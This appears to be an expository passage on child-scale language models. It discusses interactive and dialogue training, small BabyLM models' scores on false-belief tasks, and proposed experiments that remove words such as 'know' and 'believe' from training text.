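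For the 2025 round, the organisers added a track in which a model can learn by interacting with a teacher. There is some evidence that this kind of training works. In a study by Mayer Martins and colleagues, a teacher's ratings greatly improved a small model, but the gain was in storytelling.

The evidence for dialogue as training data is less encouraging. In a 2023 article, Frank worried that even the best network might fail without coherent, interactive dialogue about the here and now. But the models in the 2026 study learned from real conversations with children and didn't speed up as children do. One reason may be that they only read the transcripts. A child who says "duck" and is handed the ball finds out that something went wrong and can try again, but a model reading about the same event can't try again.

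### False belief questions for child-scale models

Dhole (2026) tested two small models on *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, a set of 19 tasks from developmental psychology. The BabyLM organisers had trained the models on 10 million and 100 million words. GPT-5.2 wrote one multiple-choice question for each task and then ten variations on it, and Dhole checked them all. Four of the tasks are about false beliefs. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 11.

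| Task | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Sally and Anne | 7 | 7 |
| Object moved while its owner is away | 4 | 7 |
| Assorted false belief stories | 7 | 9 |
| Written version of the infant looking-time test | 9 | 10 |
| Total out of 44 | 27 | 33 |

The larger model got 75% of these questions right, compared with 54% across all 19 tasks. Taken at face value, that is a surprisingly good result for a model trained on about as much language as a teenager has encountered, since Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens stayed at chance on the wine stories.

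There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The 11 questions in each task are variations on one original, so a model that happens to favour the right answer to one will probably favour it in the others. If each question had two options, a model that guessed would get seven or more right 27% of the time. The four tasks also test only false beliefs, with no true belief versions to detect a model that simply prefers an object's old place. Dhole considers the models' ability to attribute beliefs fragile because their scores varied so much between formats. The results justify testing child-scale models on the wine stories, but they don't show that 100 million words are enough.

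### Training models without "know" and "believe"

Researchers can test directly what teaches a model about beliefs by changing its training text. Hu and colleagues suggest training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", then comparing how well they reason about mental states. They credit the idea to Frank. Researchers have already used this kind of controlled training to study how models learn grammar. The same experiment could not be done with children, because nobody could raise a child who never hears these words.

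Hu and colleagues proposed the experiment as future work in 2025, and researchers were still proposing related experiments in early 2026. Trott and colleagues suggested adding possible causes of the human advantage to training one at a time, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues called for pretraining on text without standard false belief stories.

Deleting every sentence with "know" or "believe" would also remove a lot of dialogue and fiction, so the same amount of similar text would have to be removed from the comparison model's training data. A model might also learn about false claims from verbs of speaking such as "said", as de Villiers and de Villiers think children do. Testing their theory would require a third model trained without mental-state words or verbs of speaking. If talk about minds matters more than grammar, removing the mental-state words should cause most of the drop in performance.

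The test questions would also have to change, because a model that has never encountered "thinks" can't sensibly complete "David thinks the wine is in the…" Researchers would have to rely on "David goes to get the wine from the…" Even the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 nearly always failed false belief passages with that ending. An experiment with small models might therefore find no difference because neither model could do the task. Larger models would give a clearer answer, but each version would need its own pretraining run, possibly on trillions of tokens.

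Even a clear result from a model would only partly apply to children. If a model learned to predict where Maxi will search without ever reading about knowing or believing, descriptions of what people do would be enough to teach it. A four-year-old might still need to hear her father say "he thinks it's in the cupboard", because she has heard far fewer stories than the model has read.
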